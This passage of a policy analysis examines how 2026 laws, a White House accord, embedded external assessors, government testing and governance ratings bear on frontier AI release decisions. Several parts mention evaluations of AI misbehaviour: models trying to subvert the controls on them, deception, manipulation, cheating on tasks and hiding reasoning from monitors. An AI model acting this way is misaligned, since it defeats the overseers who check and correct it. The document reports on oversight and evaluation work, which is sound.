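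The Code also sets the highest expectations for boards. It suggests giving oversight to a board committee or an independent body, and assigning risk monitoring to someone who isn't responsible for research or products. This is close to the Three Lines Model that banks use. OpenAI gave the European oversight role to the directors of OpenAI Ireland Limited, the subsidiary that provides its models in the EU. Those directors could presumably refuse to offer a model in Europe, but they are badly placed to delay a worldwide launch that their parent company wants.

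Suppose the developer of Heron, the imaginary model with a faulty biology safeguard, keeps its Tuesday launch date. In California, it would have to publish its summary by Tuesday, and the attorney general could sue later if the launch broke the company's own framework. In Europe, it would also have to conclude that the risk was acceptable despite the flaw and explain why to the AI Office. A company acting in good faith can send its full report up to 15 business days late if it provides an interim report, so officials might still be reading about the flaw weeks after the launch.

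### The White House accord

The main federal development of 2026 was a set of voluntary commitments to AI safety practices, which President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed on September 29 (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*). Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, concluded that the country would stick to self-regulation.

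*Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that the companies promised to adopt "robust internal controls", hire an independent external auditor to check whether they work, and set up a board committee to evaluate the auditors' reports. Trump called the accord "morally binding". The accord also says it may make sense to turn these steps into law over time.

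Such a committee would be a real change for Google, Meta and xAI, whose safety frameworks give board committees no role in a release. It would also get information from someone other than the managers who want to launch. But the committee's job under the accord is to evaluate reports, which it could do conscientiously without having any power to delay a model.

The companies have since agreed to hire their auditors by December 31 and set dates in January for control standards and board reviews, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). The auditors' quality will matter a great deal, because few people know both auditing and AI, and six companies will be looking for them at once.

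The US government also has less formal influence. Officials can get a hosted model withdrawn even without a routine say in releases, as happened when directives led Anthropic to pull earlier Fable and Mythos models.

### How a promise becomes enforceable

Before 2026, a developer that ignored its safety framework risked bad publicity and perhaps a lawsuit over misleading statements. Under SB 53, breaking a promise in the published framework is itself a violation, and the attorney general doesn't have to show that anybody was hurt or that the promise was wise.

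This gives developers a reason to make vague promises. Heron's developer could write in its framework, "We will not release a model while we know of a way past its biology safeguards," or it could write, "We will apply appropriate safeguards." Launching on Tuesday would plainly break the first promise. To show that the launch broke the second, the attorney general would have to persuade a court that safeguards that fail one time in twenty are not appropriate. The second promise carries very little legal risk for the company, and most customers will never notice the difference.

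The fine alone is too small to explain much caution. However, investors, customers or other regulators could also use a finding that a company broke a safety law against it, which gives its lawyers reason to worry. The obvious way to reduce that risk is to keep the ambitious promises in one document and give the state a more careful one. Anthropic did this with a separate compliance framework for California, and OpenAI did so in May 2026 with its Frontier Governance Framework.

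OpenAI says it designed the document to meet the "baseline legal requirements" of the new laws. The older *Preparedness Framework* continues to cover practices that go beyond them.

| | *Preparedness Framework*, April 2025 | Frontier Governance Framework, May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| **Outside testing** | OpenAI will work with outside testers if it decides that a release warrants it and suitable testing is available. | OpenAI "may solicit and obtain input" from outside experts. |
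| **Internal models** | The procedure covers AI agents that are a major advance, even if only staff will use them. | The process covers released models and "in some cases" internal ones, for the risk that a model gets around oversight. |
| **Halting development** | OpenAI will halt work on a Critical model until it has specified adequate safeguards. | There is no promise to halt. A model with acceptable risk "may be approved for continued development". |
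| **What counts as severe** | Death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | More than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from one incident |
| **Risks covered** | Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, AI self-improvement | Also nuclear and radiological weapons, manipulation and loss of control |

Not For Private Gain calls the newer document "watered-down" and argues that the document's existence casts serious doubt on OpenAI's commitment to everything it omits. Besides the first three differences in the table, the paper objects that the newer document gives the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) a smaller role. Under the *Preparedness Framework*, the SAG is responsible for deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold and whether its safeguards are sufficient. In the newer document, the group's recommendations only inform the company's written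 justification.

OpenAI says the two documents work together, with the newer one applying the relevant parts of the *Preparedness Framework* to specific legal duties. One reason for having two is that the laws define catastrophic risk differently and set thresholds for computing power, which OpenAI's own policy lacks.

That explanation is reasonable, and calling the whole document "watered-down" is not quite fair, because it covers more kinds of risk than the *Preparedness Framework* and applies to much smaller disasters. OpenAI's old promise on outside testing was also weaker than the critics imply, because it applied only when OpenAI thought a release warranted such testing.

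The critics are right, though, about halting development, which is the most demanding promise in the *Preparedness Framework*. A lawyer could argue that if a model with acceptable risk may be approved for further development, a model with unacceptable risk may not, but that case would be much harder to win than one based on an explicit promise.

OpenAI's other promises still have some legal weight. SB 53 forbids a developer from making materially false or misleading statements anywhere about how it manages catastrophic risk, unless it made them in good faith and they were reasonable at the time. If OpenAI told the public that it followed the *Preparedness Framework* while deliberately ignoring it, the attorney general could act. The law also makes it harder to weaken the filed framework quietly, because a company must publish any material change, with its reasons, within 30 days.

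### The GPT-5.3-Codex complaint

The first public test of these rules came within six weeks of SB 53 taking effect. OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, on February 5, 2026. It was the first model the company treated as High in cybersecurity. A few days later, The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken its own framework and therefore the law.

OpenAI had not yet written the newer document, so the complaint was based on the *Preparedness Framework*'s rule that a model rated High in cybersecurity needs safeguards against misalignment before staff use it on a large scale. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI had not put those safeguards in place for GPT-5.3-Codex.

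OpenAI answered that the requirement applied only to models that combined High cyber ability with long-range autonomy, the ability to work alone for long periods. It admitted that the wording was ambiguous. Its proxy tests for autonomy and the judgment of its experts, including the SAG, suggested that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this autonomy. A spokesperson told *Fortune* that the company was confident it had complied with SB 53. Nathan Calvin of Encode replied that the text did not look ambiguous to him.

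Calvin seems to have the stronger argument about the wording. The framework's table of requirements ties the safeguards to the High cyber rating and does not mention autonomy. OpenAI's reading is also odd because it would make the duty depend on long-range autonomy. The framework lists that ability as a Research Category, with no threshold and no fixed way to measure it. OpenAI may still have been right that the model was not dangerous in this respect, but compliance with SB 53 depends on whether the company followed its framework.

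California's attorney general would not confirm or deny an investigation, and no enforcement action has become public. In September, Not For Private Gain still described the violation as something "some have claimed". If the attorney general never responds, other developers will learn that they can settle a disputed clause by announcing what they meant by it.

It would be harder to make the same complaint about a model released today. OpenAI's filed framework has a level that closely matches High in cybersecurity, but it promises "appropriate" mitigations and does not tie any particular safeguard to that level. This wording leaves OpenAI less exposed on the point that had caused it trouble three months earlier, though the company may have had other reasons for choosing it. The *Preparedness Framework* still contains the old requirement.

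### Assessors inside OpenAI

Until recently, most outside evaluators tested a nearly finished model shortly before its launch. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late, because a misaligned model could do damage while only the developer's staff are using it, and too narrow, because many risks depend on the company's monitoring and procedures as much as on the model. Testers who saw only the final version could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which began much earlier in development.

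Evaluators also worked under restrictive terms. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI gave it the model's raw reasoning and a version without the usual safeguards. But METR had signed a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve what METR published.

After the Hugging Face incident, Anthropic promised to let independent evaluators work inside the company, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised "employee-like access" on September 12. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that by September 22 OpenAI had published principles for such work, which allow time to fix problems before assessors publish them. On November 16, OpenAI named four organizations as its first embedded assessors.

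| Assessor | What it is looking at | Known terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to subvert the controls on them, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months; two public reports |
| METR | Misaligned behavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run; a second assessment would test its monitors | METR sets its own priorities within the agreed access |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's alignment tests detect deception, manipulation and cheating on tasks | Six weeks from early December; no payment |
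| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | OpenAI's own researchers are the main audience |

Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, has described the terms of its access in the most detail. According to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce's staff can use a few models, including at least one that OpenAI has not released, and can read the models' raw reasoning, records of earlier tests and safety case documents. OpenAI approves each person Transluce sends and decides on any request for more access. Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused.

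Disagreements between Transluce and OpenAI go first to a contact at OpenAI and then to its executives and the Safety and Security Committee (SSC). If that fails, Transluce can take a concern directly to the SSC. Transluce has editorial control over its report, but OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential material, and Transluce cannot publish results about unreleased models. The SSC gets the complete version of the report.

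That last term may be the most important in the program. The committee can compare management's account with an unedited report from outsiders who have seen internal records, if its part-time members have time to do so.

Under the terms quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), Apollo can publish something it learned in conversation with OpenAI employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal. OpenAI cannot demand that Apollo remove a finding merely because it is unfavorable. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls the right to explain its limits publicly an essential part of the pilot.

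The published terms don't give assessors any say over a release. OpenAI could launch a new model on the second day of Transluce's six weeks. An assessor who found something alarming could warn OpenAI's executives, and Transluce could warn the SSC, but somebody at OpenAI or the Foundation would have to act on the warning.

### Is this employee-like access?

Transluce says that its access is not comparable to an employee's. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, as saying that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Apollo's staff can talk freely only with people whom OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches them, they must involve OpenAI before having a substantive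 conversation.

The rule about conversations is probably the more damaging. An engineer who knows that a monitor was switched off for a week may be willing to mention it over lunch, but unwilling if the company has to be told about the meeting first, especially after the dismissals in October. The company told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to more people, that no standards yet exist for this kind of work, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

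Some limits have legitimate reasons, since Slack contains personal messages, customers' information and details that could help someone steal a model. But OpenAI could have allowed searches of relevant channels, or let assessors hear from any employee in confidence while keeping its controls on publication.

Apollo has since complained more sharply. Its head of research said OpenAI had treated the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training", according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). Researchers at Nightingale thought Apollo might not be able to reach a definite conclusion. The pilot has months left, so OpenAI could still give Apollo more access.

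The assessors' independence varies too. Transluce is taking no money from OpenAI. Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's work looks a lot like contract work for OpenAI, and he cites a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, an idea Goodfire reportedly turned down. He still thinks OpenAI picked four credible organizations, and he welcomes the program but argues that it does not fulfill Altman's promise.

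GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, published in September, sets a higher standard by recommending continuous assessments, detailed public reports at least once a quarter and clear ways to escalate a problem. OpenAI's pilots cover selected questions, and those whose length is known last from six weeks to four months. But the pilots do have a route to the SSC, which many earlier evaluations lacked.

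### Testing by governments

The American and British governments have run their own tests of new models since 2024. In their December 2024 report on OpenAI's o1, the two countries' AI safety institutes described their findings as preliminary and a partial assessment at one point in time (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024). They measured the model's abilities in certain areas and did not try to judge its overall risk. OpenAI did not need a passing result from the institutes to release o1.

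Governments have some advantages over private assessors. They can employ people with security clearances, which matters for nuclear weapons and some cyberattacks, and they don't need OpenAI as a customer. But government institutes, like private evaluators, have depended on developers to provide models early enough to test, and a developer that dislikes the results could give them less access next time.

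The Astra tests by the UK institute, since renamed the AI Security Institute, revealed a problem that OpenAI's closest test had missed. But OpenAI published the system card before the institute had finished its follow-up experiments. A regulator with power over releases could have asked OpenAI to wait for the results.

A government institute that receives a finished model can find out what an attacker could do with it, but would have more trouble finding out whether OpenAI's monitors ran on every internal test in June, or whether training taught a model to hide its reasoning. Assessors embedded at OpenAI can examine such things if the company lets them see the records.

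In *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), OpenAI argues for third-party assessments as a way to confirm its safety claims and guard against blind spots. In this role, outside assessors provide evidence for OpenAI's decision, and its legal framework treats them the same way.

### Grades for company governance

Independent ratings cover a whole company instead of one model. The best known is the AI Safety Index from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for tighter control of advanced AI. For the July 2025 edition, a panel of experts graded seven developers on 33 indicators in six areas, including governance and accountability.

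| Company | Governance and accountability, July 2025 | Overall, July 2025 | Overall, December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | A− | C+ | C+ |
| OpenAI | C− | C | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | D | C− | C |
| xAI | C− | D | D |
| Meta | D− | D | D |

The graders used public documents and companies' answers to a questionnaire. In the answers published by the Future of Life Institute (2025), OpenAI reported that the US and UK institutes and several private evaluators had tested early versions of its o3 model and the versions it was considering for launch. The questionnaire helps readers find out who tested a model, but a company that answers carefully may get credit that a less cooperative one misses.

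The index gave Anthropic a high governance grade, while *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored it far below OpenAI for oversight by a board risk committee. The results differ because the two ratings measured different things. The index gave weight to a company's legal structure and how it treats whistleblowers, so Anthropic benefited from its Long-Term Benefit Trust. The paper checked the written safety framework for a board committee.

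Neither grade shows whether directors could have stopped a particular launch, because graders have to judge the arrangements from the outside. The grades also predate Anthropic's 2026 policy changes, the White House accord and OpenAI's embedded assessors. An investor or official comparing release decisions would do better to ask each company how many launches its directors had delayed, and for how long.
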